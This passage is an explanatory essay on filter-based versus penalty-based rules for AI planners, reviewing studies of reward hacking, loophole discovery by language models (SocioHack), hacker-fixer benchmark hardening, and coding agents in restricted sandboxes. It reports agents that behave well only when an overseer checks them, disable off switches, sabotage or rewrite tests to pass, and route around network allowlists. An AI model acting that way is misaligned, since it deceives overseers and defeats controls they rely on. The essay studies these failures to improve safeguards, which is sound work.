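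Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out when preferences have this form. Standard expected utility theory, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, represents preferences by a single number. It assumes continuity, which means that if you prefer p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good to you as q. If r is a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe option, then no gamble involving r can be as good as a safe option q, and continuity fails. Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, preferences can still be represented by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order.

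In an example from the paper, an agent crosses a grid where leaving some squares carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. Starting from one square, it goes left because that is safer, giving up a large reward on the right. From another square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and takes the larger reward.

A lexical ordering also differs from a filter. A filter that allows any plan with less than a 1 percent risk treats 0.5 percent and 0.4 percent alike, but a lexical planner would give up any amount of reward to lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. If every available plan breaks the rule, a filter leaves no plan to choose, while a lexical planner takes the most valuable of the forbidden plans. Systems can also learn lexical preferences. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that maximize one reward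 first and a second only as far as the first allows, and they apply them to safety constraints.

### When a learner runs into a filter

The planners above have the rule built in. A system in training may encounter the rule only as an external filter that keeps changing its actions. Whether it learns to get around the filter depends on how it learns.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied this in general terms in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In their model, the learner proposes an action, but a filter, a human overseer or damage to a robot may change what happens. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the model to make it clearer that the learner sees the state of the world but not the modification. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner might get around a filter. It can move to situations where the filter interferes less, for example by hiding from an overseer,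 or it can change its behavior so that it doesn't trigger the filter.

They tested this with a task that an agent could do in a simulation or in reality. The agent could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Complete | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

The agent chose whether to work in the simulation or in reality, but 10 percent of the time it was sent to the other one. Whenever it entered reality, an overseer first checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer made it abort the real task, for a reward of −3. The researchers trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same behavior every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

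| Algorithm | Preferred place | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that always preferred reality and completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategies algorithm did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. No one told the algorithm about the overseer, but it tries out whole patterns of behavior and keeps those that earn more, and this pattern earned the most.

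Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and it ignored the overseer because it updated only the estimate for the action that took place. When the overseer replaced "exploit" with "abort", Q-learning recorded the −3 under "abort", and "exploit" kept its high estimate. Langlois and Everitt proved that once Q-learning converges, it behaves as though the overseer never changed its actions. Virtual Sarsa does the same. Empirical Sarsa accounts for what the overseer will do later but not for what it does to the current action, so it learned to stay out of reality but not to behave well there.

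Ignoring filters has a drawback. In another test, Q-learning left its off switch alone, whereas evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa disabled theirs. But when the agents could drink whisky, which gave a small reward and made their later actions partly random, Q-learning drank it and the other two didn't. Q-learning treats an overseer's interruption and its own drunkenness the same way because both modify its actions.

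The environments are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every action in every situation. Even so, the results show that not every system trained on rewards learns to get around a filter. They also show that one kind of learner does so without any explicit penalty for proposing a forbidden action, because the loss of reward from being blocked is enough. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter.

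Q-learning doesn't recognize filters, which can be a problem for people who want it to learn the rules. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) tested a version of Q-learning in a maze that rejected most actions. To the learner, a rejected action is the same as standing still for one step. If the best available action is worth 1, a rejected one ends up worth about 0.99, so the learner hardly distinguishes them. It kept trying forbidden actions and reached the exit only 20 percent of the time. It learned to avoid them when its training included an extra term that pushed their value below that of permitted actions.

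The same choice comes up in current systems. *BALLAST* (2026), a defense system for industrial control networks, has a shield that blocks dangerous actions before they reach the plant. When the agent exceeds certain safety limits, the system records the attempted action with a penalty, so that the agent can "learn the shape of the mask". If the system recorded the safe fallback instead, the agent would learn that the fallback was bad. After training, the shield still stepped in about 10 percent of the time. Because this design filters actions during operation and also penalizes them during training, a system may not fit just one of the two categories.

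When the filter hides forbidden actions during training, the system may never learn which ones they are. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) found that systems trained this way collapsed on difficult tasks without the filter. Training them to predict which actions were valid largely fixed this.

A learner that ignores its filter can still undermine the rule. In Langlois and Everitt's task, a blocked agent had to abort, which ended its search. Under the adaptive shield described earlier, the system immediately switches to the best action still allowed, without learning anything about the filter.

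### Telling the two designs apart

A filter and a penalty can both produce perfect compliance, so we have to change the problem to find out which one a planner has.

One test is to raise the stakes. Suppose every plan becomes worth 20 times as much, while the penalty stays at 30. Mill Street now scores 2,000 − 30 = 1,970 and the lane 1,960, so the penalty planner breaks the rule. The filtering planner still takes the lane. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes testing language models this way, by holding the rule fixed and varying how much depends on the task. A model that makes a fixed linear trade-off should break the rule more often as the stakes rise.

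Another test is to change the penalty. A penalty planner that breaks the rule at a penalty of 1 obeys at 3, while a filtering planner obeys at both. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the level of enforcement and the wording of the rule, with 25 trials for each combination. OpenAI's GPT-OSS always complied, whichever of seven verbs the rule used. When the rule said what the regulator "expects", xAI's Grok complied in at least 92 percent of trials at all four levels of enforcement. When the rule only "encourages" the behavior, Grok's compliance rose from 0 to 4, 64 and 92 percent as enforcement increased. So the same model can look like a filtering planner or a penalty planner depending on one word. For Google's Gemini, calling a medium-sized penalty a "charge" instead of a "fine" lowered compliance by 36 points, as if the penalty had become a price.

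We can also move the limit. Suppose one planner has a filter on daily trips and another has a 5-minute penalty for each trip over the limit. At limits of 9 and 8, both make exactly as many trips as the limit allows. At a limit of 5, the shadow price is 10, which exceeds the penalty, so the penalty planner makes 7.5 trips while the filtering planner makes 5. Small changes in the limit instead help tell a maximizer from a goal-tester. A goal-tester that has settled on 6 trips has no reason to change when the limit drops from 9 to 8.

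A violation in any of these tests is strong evidence that the planner does not use a strict filter. Compliance is weaker evidence that it does, because the planner may instead apply a penalty larger than any gain available in the test.

### When the rule holds

Several changes to the van problem would prevent erosion, and only some of them involve the rule. The town could forbid any route that causes more than one complaint a week. This would exclude both A and B, but the planner would need to predict complaints. In a small enough domain, such as Arbital's tic-tac-toe board or the grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), we can check everything in advance. In the grid worlds, the software calculates the risk of every action in every situation before training starts and blocks the ones that are too risky. An agent trying to cross a field of lava therefore can't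 find a way of falling in that the software hasn't checked.

The planner could also stop searching when it hits the rule. If it reports "Mill Street is closed" and waits for a person to choose, it will not find the lane, but it will be much less useful. A planner too weak to find the lane is also safe, but only until someone upgrades it.

The innocent plan could also become better. If a new bypass made the ring road worth 99, both maximizers that obeyed the original ban would take it. The maximizer with the penalty of 1 would also take it if the penalty rose slightly.

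Finally, the company could change the goal so that complaints count. If each weekly complaint takes 5 minutes off a route's score, Mill Street scores 50, the lane 49 and the ring road 60, and the planner takes the ring road even without a ban. This planner weighs the harm itself instead of the breach of a rule. But the deduction has to be large enough. At 3 minutes per complaint, Mill Street scores 70, the lane 68.6 and the ring road 60, so the planner goes back to Mill Street without a ban and takes the lane with the original ban.

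## Language models trained under a growing list of closed loopholes

In the van example, we put the lane behind the school on the planner's list ourselves. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models find such routes without being shown them. They trained models to score well in simulated rule systems. Each time a model found a loophole, they closed it and continued training.

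Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. The researchers based 32 of them on real regulations that authorities had amended after people found loopholes, removing the amendments and keeping them as an answer key. One is a US rule on when company insiders may trade their own shares. Another covers the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. For another 20 systems, GPT-5.1 wrote rules around a planted loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-5.1 then made versions of those 20 systems set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had read about real institutions.

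In each round, the model reads the rules, its role, the patches so far and a list of what earns and loses points. In a social media system, for example, it gains 1 point per 1,000 views and loses 100 if the platform suspends its account. It then writes six plans in ordinary prose. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to actions from a fixed list, applies a hidden description of their effects, and adds up the points. After the round, Gemini writes a plain-language patch for each successful exploit. A standard run lasts ten rounds, or 60 plans. The main model was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. It was told to aim for a high score, and its prompt never mentioned loopholes.

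### How a patch acts as a filter

The reward for a plan depends on the points it earns and on an eligibility score η:

- η = 0 if the plan violates any patch or is malformed;
- η = 0.5 if it obeys the patches but doesn't beat the best score so far;
- η = 1 if it obeys the patches and sets a new record.

The eligible plans in a round also get a number q between 0 and 1, according to how their points rank. The reward is

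R = η + q if η is above zero, and R = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the record stands at 300 points and the model writes these six plans. If the values of q are evenly spaced, the rewards are as follows.

| Points | Obeys the patches | η | q | Reward | Reward minus the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | No | 0 | None | 0 | −0.92 |
| 400 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.08 |
| 250 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.33 |
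| 200 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.08 |
| 100 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| 50 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.42 |

Training makes plans like those with a positive number in the last column more likely, and the others less likely. The plan worth 10,000 points would still get zero if it were worth a million, while even the worst permitted plan gets 0.5. The patches work as a filter because no benefit can make up for violating one.

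Extra points can't offset a violation, but the model can still learn to propose borderline plans that Gemini might reject, because it learns from average rewards and can't predict Gemini's judgment with certainty. Suppose a certain kind of plan gets a reward of 2 when Gemini accepts it and 0 when Gemini rejects it. If Gemini accepts it 80 percent of the time, the average reward is 1.6, which is more than a safe plan that always gets 1. A planner with a built-in filter would have no reason to take this risk.

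### What the models found

Liu and colleagues counted a historical amendment as rediscovered if at least one plan exploited the loophole that the amendment closed. The trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the amendments. Its precision was 90.85 percent, so about nine in ten of the exploits it found matched a real amendment. The researchers compared training with three kinds of search that used the same number of plans but left the model unchanged.

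| Method | Amendments rediscovered | Precision | Planted loopholes found, realistic systems | Planted loopholes found, invented worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Writing all the plans at once, with no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting round by round, with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
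| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Four other open models, trained in the same way, rediscovered between 46.25 and 51.88 percent.

One of the real systems rewards a traveler for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where the traveler books a connecting flight through the city they want to reach and skips the last leg. It advised taking only carry-on luggage, because a checked bag would continue to the ticketed destination, and keeping frequent flyer accounts off these bookings.

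Gemini matched this one plan to nine of the ten amendments in the answer key, which seems generous. One of the matches is based on a suggestion to compare fuel surcharges. A separate, much longer run on the same system rediscovered only seven amendments in total. The advice about frequent flyer accounts is also only loosely a permitted plan, because in this system the airline can confiscate miles from travelers who break its contract, and the advice helps the traveler avoid getting caught.

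### Penalties from zero to twenty times

The lists of points include losses as well as gains, so the model was trained with some penalties. To test how much the penalties mattered, Liu and colleagues multiplied them by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 in all 32 historical systems. With a multiplier of 20, the model loses 2,000 points for a suspended account instead of 100. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed the share of amendments that the model eventually rediscovered.

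The multiplier applied only to the negative terms in the scoring list, such as the loss for a suspended account. A plan that violated a patch got zero reward at every setting of the multiplier. The sweep therefore doesn't show that tougher penalties for violating patches would fail.

The most useful setting for our question is zero, which removes every penalty from the score. The model could then pursue only gains, and no gain could override a patch. It still found about as many loopholes as it did with penalties. This is the closest SocioHack comes to a planner that never weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit, and it supports the result of the van example.

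The researchers also tried to restrain the training itself on three of the historical systems. Without restraint, the model rediscovered 70 percent of the amendments. Making its writing less random lowered this to 57 percent at the strictest setting, while making it more random raised it to 80 percent. Other methods, such as keeping the model close to its original behavior or periodically resetting what it had learned, gave figures between 63 and 73 percent. In each system, a difference of 10 points is a single amendment, so most of these changes are too small to interpret.

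### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems.

| System | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round | Amendments rediscovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
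| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. In the drug patent and credit card systems, later plans kept the mechanism of earlier exploits but borrowed the wording of the patches, which made them look more compliant. The researchers explain that many patches banned the visible behavior that had earned points but left the underlying mechanism alone. This is patch resistance as Arbital defines it, although here a machine wrote the patches.

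They conclude that finding and patching loopholes becomes a contest that doesn't settle down. Their figures are more mixed. The best scores mostly came early, so the patches limited how much the later loopholes were worth. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the five systems. When every plan in a round fails, all the rewards are zero, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that round. Training may simply have stalled under dozens of patches. The procedure didn't test whether an honest plan could still have passed, which matters a great deal.

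The drug patent run also resembles real legal history. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, a US drug company can pause approval of a generic for 30 months by suing its maker over a patent. The first patch stopped companies from stacking these pauses, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited deals in which a company pays its generic rival to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened such deals to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches restricted minor reformulations and "product hopping", where a company moves patients to a slightly different drug before the generic arrives. Bills in Congress would restrict some of these practices, but none has become law.

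Each of these fixes left the company with the same reason to delay generics, so it is plausible that the industry and the model moved on to similar substitutes. But this is a single case, and Liu and colleagues call the matching order a tendency, not a guarantee. Gemini wrote the patches, and its training data presumably included accounts of both reforms.

The researchers also asked the model to judge its own discoveries, and it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative. It was good at flagging plans that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, but bad at flagging those that relied on a procedural ambiguity. The model often refused when told outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused during training, when it was just asked for a high score. A safeguard that reacts to harmful wording is unlikely to be triggered by such a request.

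### How much did the patches contribute?

The untrained model, writing all its plans at once with no patches, rediscovered over half of the amendments. It already knew these loopholes or could work them out without having earlier plans blocked. When the researchers gave it the growing list of patches, it rediscovered fewer. Patches redirect a model's search only if it can think of other plans, and a model that doesn't learn may soon run out of them.

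Liu and colleagues don't report a run with training but no patches, which would separate the effects of the two. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of the hockey video game NHL 26, offers a rough substitute. Its system learned to score against a computer-controlled goalie. When the researchers trained it repeatedly with the same reward and left the goalie unchanged, it kept finding the same few ways to score, all from similar positions. They expected this method to find other exploits only after they fixed the goalie. Patches may therefore be what leads a trained system to new exploits.

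In the invented worlds, training did 8.5 points worse than writing all the plans at once. The researchers point out that each of these systems centers on one planted loophole, so there is little left to find after that. This would explain why training didn't help, but not why it did worse. A model trained only on the historical systems did over 15 points better on both invented sets than models trained on those sets directly. That figure is inflated because it uses the best of several saved versions of the model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model learned something general about finding loopholes, not mainly how to find ones it had read about.

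The reward formula also pushes the search harder than most real settings would. An honest plan that has reached its maximum can't set another record, so it can no longer earn the higher eligibility score, while a more extreme plan still can. A van company satisfied with any reasonably fast route would put much less pressure on its planner. The 61 percent figure therefore comes from a system that rewards new records, and we shouldn't expect the same rate from every planner with a filter.

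Finally, Gemini did nearly all the judging. On a sample of 100 pairs of plans and amendments, it agreed with human annotators 93 times, although the two initial annotators agreed with each other on only 83. In another sample, annotators accepted Gemini's reading of a plan's actions in 89.8 percent of their judgments. When the researchers asked the trained model which of two plans Gemini would score higher, it was right only 53.7 percent of the time, so it probably wasn't just exploiting Gemini's scoring preferences. But none of these checks covered Gemini's decisions on whether a plan violated a patch. Those are the decisions we would most want people to check, because erosion requires that the rule stay unbroken.

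Such judgments can go wrong even where right answers exist. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked an AI attacker for faulty code that would pass a task's tests. The attacker seemed to succeed on 14 tasks, but for three of them the only code that passed was the correct solution.

### Coding environments where the search came up empty

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models from the Chinese electronics company, describes patching loopholes until the process did reach an end. Much of the training used coding tasks in which an agent must fix a known bug in an old version of a program, and tests check the result. The real fix is usually public, so the agent can pass by looking it up. In one case, an agent that had to repair pytest, a popular testing tool, installed a newer version to read the answer.

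Xiaomi's engineers deleted later versions from each project's history, cleared out leftover files that might contain the solution, and restricted network access. They then ran a "hack agent" to look for ways to cheat, guided by examples from earlier training. It found many that the engineers had never seen. They closed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any environment.

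The two projects closed loopholes in very different ways. A SocioHack patch is a sentence describing what a plan may not do. The scoring stays the same, so it still rewards cheap flights or delayed generics, and a plan that achieves them can pass if its description differs slightly from the forbidden one. Xiaomi mostly removed what the exploits needed. Once the fixed version of a program is gone and the network is closed, an agent can't recover it by rewording its plan. The leaks also had a common cause, since in each case the agent could reach a copy of the answer, and a prepared computer has far fewer places where a copy might remain than a body of law has ambiguities.

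The searchers also differed. SocioHack trained its model against the patches over successive rounds. The hack agent's failure to find more loopholes shows only that this agent couldn't find them with the examples and budget it had. Xiaomi expected the models to discover new shortcuts as they learned, so its engineers kept auditing their work. An AI grader also set the reward to zero for any solution it confirmed as cheating. The share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent throughout training. That figure excludes any cheating the grader missed, and the repairs can't be the only reason it was low, because the models had earlier trained on corrected examples of their own cheating.

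Cheating can be much more common when loopholes are left open. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early training run, agents used exposed solutions in 12.33 percent of their attempts at one set of coding tasks. These made up 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

### Does patching usually converge?

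Several other teams tested this in 2026 by alternating between an AI attacker that finds exploits and an AI that patches them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* Their patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits. But when the attacker searched again, the number of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10 percent on those four, and two of them reached zero within three rounds. These four already kept the agent well separated from the program that scores it. Where the agent and the scoring program shared an environment, the attacker could get around almost any patch, and the researchers concluded that such benchmarks needed a new design.

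*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly complete success in patching KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast code for graphics processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 76 percent of its attempts before the repairs and in none from the eighth round on. But patching had not converged against the attacker used during the repairs, a weaker model that could read the scoring program and was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. One of these exploits left the submitted code slow and sabotaged the reference program that the benchmark timed it against, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

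The same study shows that closing loopholes can also block honest work. On KernelBench, the researchers checked each patch against only one reference solution. The final scoring program stopped every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution in their tests. They then had to relax two of the defenses, which let 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions pass while still blocking Gemini's attacks. When they relaxed the round 5 program in the same way, however, attacks succeeded 61 percent of the time. SocioHack did not check whether honest plans could still pass, so a last round in which nothing passes could mean either that only the loopholes were closed or that honest plans were blocked too.

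On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the loop cut successful attacks from 39 to 17 percent. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. Some tasks could not be fixed. One asked the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody could recover it, but the scoring program could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method by moving scoring to a separate environment before repairs began. They then tested 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the one making the repairs.

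| Stage | Successful attacks without seeing the scoring program | Successful attacks after reading it | Honest attempts that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Scoring moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, based on up to 15 exploits | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated attacks and repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair clearly worked better than a single repair, because each new attack had to get past the previous fix. The attacks' success rate kept falling over the rounds, but an attacker that could read the scoring program still succeeded most of the time. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before the repairs. Afterward, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them.

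Patches written in ordinary language can leave loopholes open too. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models write rubrics for grading open-ended medical answers. An attacker then writes a useless answer that satisfies as much of the rubric as possible, for instance by mentioning every expected topic without giving any facts. The attacker wins unless an honest answer beats the useless one by a clear margin. By this strict standard, it beat nearly 99 percent of the original rubrics, and it kept finding new loopholes in some of the repaired ones. The procedure stops after two rounds to save computing power, and rubrics that the attacker can still beat are used in training anyway. Even so, the model trained on repaired rubrics did considerably better on a separate medical test than one trained on unrepaired rubrics, so patches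 can help even if they don't close every loophole.

Whether a model goes back to cheating can also depend on how much reward it earns honestly, not just on repairs. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first, the models wrote tests that their own solutions failed. They then stopped cheating and tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded, so they returned to the tests and replaced them with lines that always passed. On easier problems, one model earned enough reward from correct solutions that it never returned to cheating, while the other, which solved fewer problems, still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted toward training, both models went back to cheating sooner.

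## Coding agents in restricted computers

SocioHack rewarded models for breaking their own records, which few real jobs do. A coding agent usually just has to get something working, often on a company computer that blocks the usual method. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such computers.

The experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the command-line benchmark from the patching experiments. It tested twelve combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the lowest level, the agent had administrator rights, open internet access and permission to write anywhere. The middle level removed the administrator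 rights. The strictest level also made system files read-only and limited network connections to sites on an allowlist.

The operating system enforced these limits, and before every run the researchers tried to bypass them to make sure they held. The limits therefore worked as a filter, and an agent that tried a forbidden command lost only time and computing power. Nobody told the agents about the policy. They saw only the errors any program would get, such as a message that the file system is read-only.

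### Few agents gave up quickly

At the strictest level, seven of the tasks have no permitted solution. The researchers confirmed that each of the other 82 has at least one. These results cover only those 82 tasks.

| Outcome of the run | Unrestricted | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
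| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Of the failures that the strictest level added, about 59 percent were timeouts and 37 percent were wrong solutions. Davidovich and colleagues conclude that agents don't give up more often under restrictions, but their measure supports only a narrower claim, because it counts a run as stopped early only if it is among the shortest tenth for its task. An agent that searched for a long time and then admitted failure would be recorded as having produced a wrong solution.

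To see where the extra effort went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex on two tasks, 100 times each with no restrictions and 100 times each at the strictest level. They read all 200 restricted runs. The first task was to compile CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language. Luna succeeded in 84 percent of the restricted runs, about as often as without restrictions, but the median cost of a run nearly tripled. The second task was to build Caffe, an older machine-learning library, and train it on a standard set of images. The cost tripled on this task too, and success fell from 90 to 29 percent.

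The researchers attributed 97 percent of the added cost to building workarounds. When a route was blocked, the agent rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for the data elsewhere. Most runs on the Caffe task still failed, and a failed run cost slightly more than a successful one. Only a few runs stopped soon after hitting a block.

How much agents spent getting around the limits depended heavily on the model. On the 82 solvable tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell only from 81.7 to 79.3 percent, while its costs rose by 68 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 72.4 to 58.9 percent, and its costs rose by 20 percent. When the researchers ran Grok in Codex instead of its own harness, its costs on the full set of tasks still roughly doubled, so the harness can't fully explain the increase.

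These agents are close to the goal-tester in the van example. Each task comes with tests that a solution either passes or fails, so a barely adequate solution scores as well as an elegant one. Replacement needs only a goal test and a search that continues, and these agents had both. They had no penalty to weigh against the benefit of a violation, because the computer never let a violation succeed.

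### When the standard solution is blocked

Terminal-Bench's own solutions still worked at the strictest level for 50 of the 82 solvable tasks. They failed for the other 32, and the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits. Some were almost identical to the originals, while others reached the goal in a completely different way.

| Task | What the standard solution needed | What the researchers used |
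| --- | --- | --- |
| Modify a statistical model | A package from CRAN, the main archive for the language R | The same package from a copy on GitHub |
| Run a language model | Model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data | Identical files from Hugging Face's older storage at Amazon |
| Find the best chess move | The chess engine Stockfish | A short program that looks for a move giving immediate checkmate |
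| Fix overlong lines in a document | Python, which the computer didn't have | Perl, which it did |
| Summarize log files | Tools from a blocked server | Nothing new, because the tools turned out to be unnecessary |

On these 32 tasks, where the standard route was closed, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, so they still succeeded more than three-quarters as often as before. Their average cost rose to about 2.6 times its unrestricted level. On the other 50 tasks, the success rate went from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from noise, and costs rose by 14 percent.

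That figure is slightly too low, because the official tests sometimes missed a good substitute. One task was to build the database program SQLite. The agents built it in their workspace, where they were allowed to write, but the test checked only the place where an administrator would have installed it, so every run failed. When the researchers extended the test to check the workspace too, 80.6 percent of the runs passed.

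In another task, the agents needed R software for statistical sampling. In 31 of 36 runs, the restrictions blocked the request to CRAN's main servers. The agents then tried other servers until they found the package in one of Ubuntu's permitted archives. Nearly all of them computed correct results, but each had installed the software where only its own script could find it, so tests that opened a new R session failed every time.

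### An allowlist of 205 domains

The strictest level used an allowlist, which Yudkowsky recommends over a blocklist. All network traffic went through a program that blocked every domain except the 205 on the list. Davidovich and colleagues adapted the list from the default one for the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so it is close to one that people use. It includes GitHub, the main Python and JavaScript package archives, Ubuntu's software servers and several large cloud services.

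The standard solutions to 36 tasks need outside domains, 30 in total. Nine were already on the allowlist, and the researchers deliberately left out the other 21 rather than tailor the list to the benchmark. The missing domains helped to break the standard solution in 17 of the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. The allowlist by itself made only one task impossible, because a permitted source supplied an equivalent for everything else.

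The exception asks how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a certain dataset contains. Answering it properly requires a file that only Hugging Face provides, and no permitted site has a copy. Even so, 13 runs passed by submitting exactly the right number. In one that the researchers describe, the allowlist had blocked the download and the agent never obtained the data. The model may have memorized the answer, and the test only checked whether the number appeared in the answer file. (The other six impossible tasks have nothing to do with the allowlist. Their instructions say to put something in a folder that is read-only.)

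So much got through because the list allows whole sites rather than individual files. Anyone can publish files on GitHub, and a single entry on the list covers every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where a great many customers store data. The 205 entries therefore admit files from many publishers, including some whose own sites are not on the list. For example, the list blocked Hugging Face's website but not its older storage at Amazon, where the substitute matched the blocked file byte for byte.

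Whether this counts as erosion depends on what the list is for. It stops a company's agents from connecting to unknown servers, but if the goal is to keep unreviewed models off the company's computers, it fails as soon as someone uploads a copy to GitHub. The company could approve individual files instead of sites, but that would delay a lot of harmless work. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, not how well they protected anything, so their results are good evidence of replacement but don't show how much erosion occurred.

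### Obstacles and prohibitions

We can distinguish an *obstacle*, which stops an action nobody objects to, from a *prohibition*, which stops an action because somebody objects to it or to its result. A jammed door to a records room is an obstacle, and an employee who gets in through the side door has solved a problem. If a manager locked the door to keep staff away from the records, the locked door is a prohibition, and an employee who gets in through the side door has defeated its purpose.

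A planner that does pure means-end search treats an obstacle and a prohibition alike, because it drops the blocked action from its options without recording why it was blocked. If the front door is ruled out for either reason, the planner takes the side door, which is still an option. We want a capable assistant to work around obstacles this way, but working around a prohibition may erode it.

The agents in the restricted computers faced prohibitions that looked like obstacles, so finding another route was competence rather than evasion. Anthropic and OpenAI run safety classifiers on requests to their models, and these flagged 29 runs under the strictest restrictions and 28 under none. The flags depended mostly on the subject of the task, so the workarounds apparently didn't look like misuse.

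The agents often retried network requests that had been blocked, but they never retried after blocks that looked final, such as a read-only file system. About a third of the 2,051 runs with complete records at the strictest level hit at least one block. Runs that hit a network block hit 10.5 of them on average, and the researchers roughly estimate that 62 percent of all network blocks were repeat attempts to reach a site already blocked in the same run. A refused download might work a minute later, while a read-only folder will probably stay read-only. Some of the repetition is also automatic, because package installers retry by default. In either case, the pattern reflects whether an action might still work, which is separate from whether anyone objects to it.

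The code for a refused web request officially means "forbidden", although sites also send it when a login is missing or when they suspect a bot. A careful agent that has no administrator rights, can't change system files and can't reach most of the internet has good reason to think it is on a managed company computer. The counts don't show whether any agent concluded this. Even if some did, the conclusion might not have changed their behavior much, since a company that locks its system files usually expects people to install things in their own workspace.

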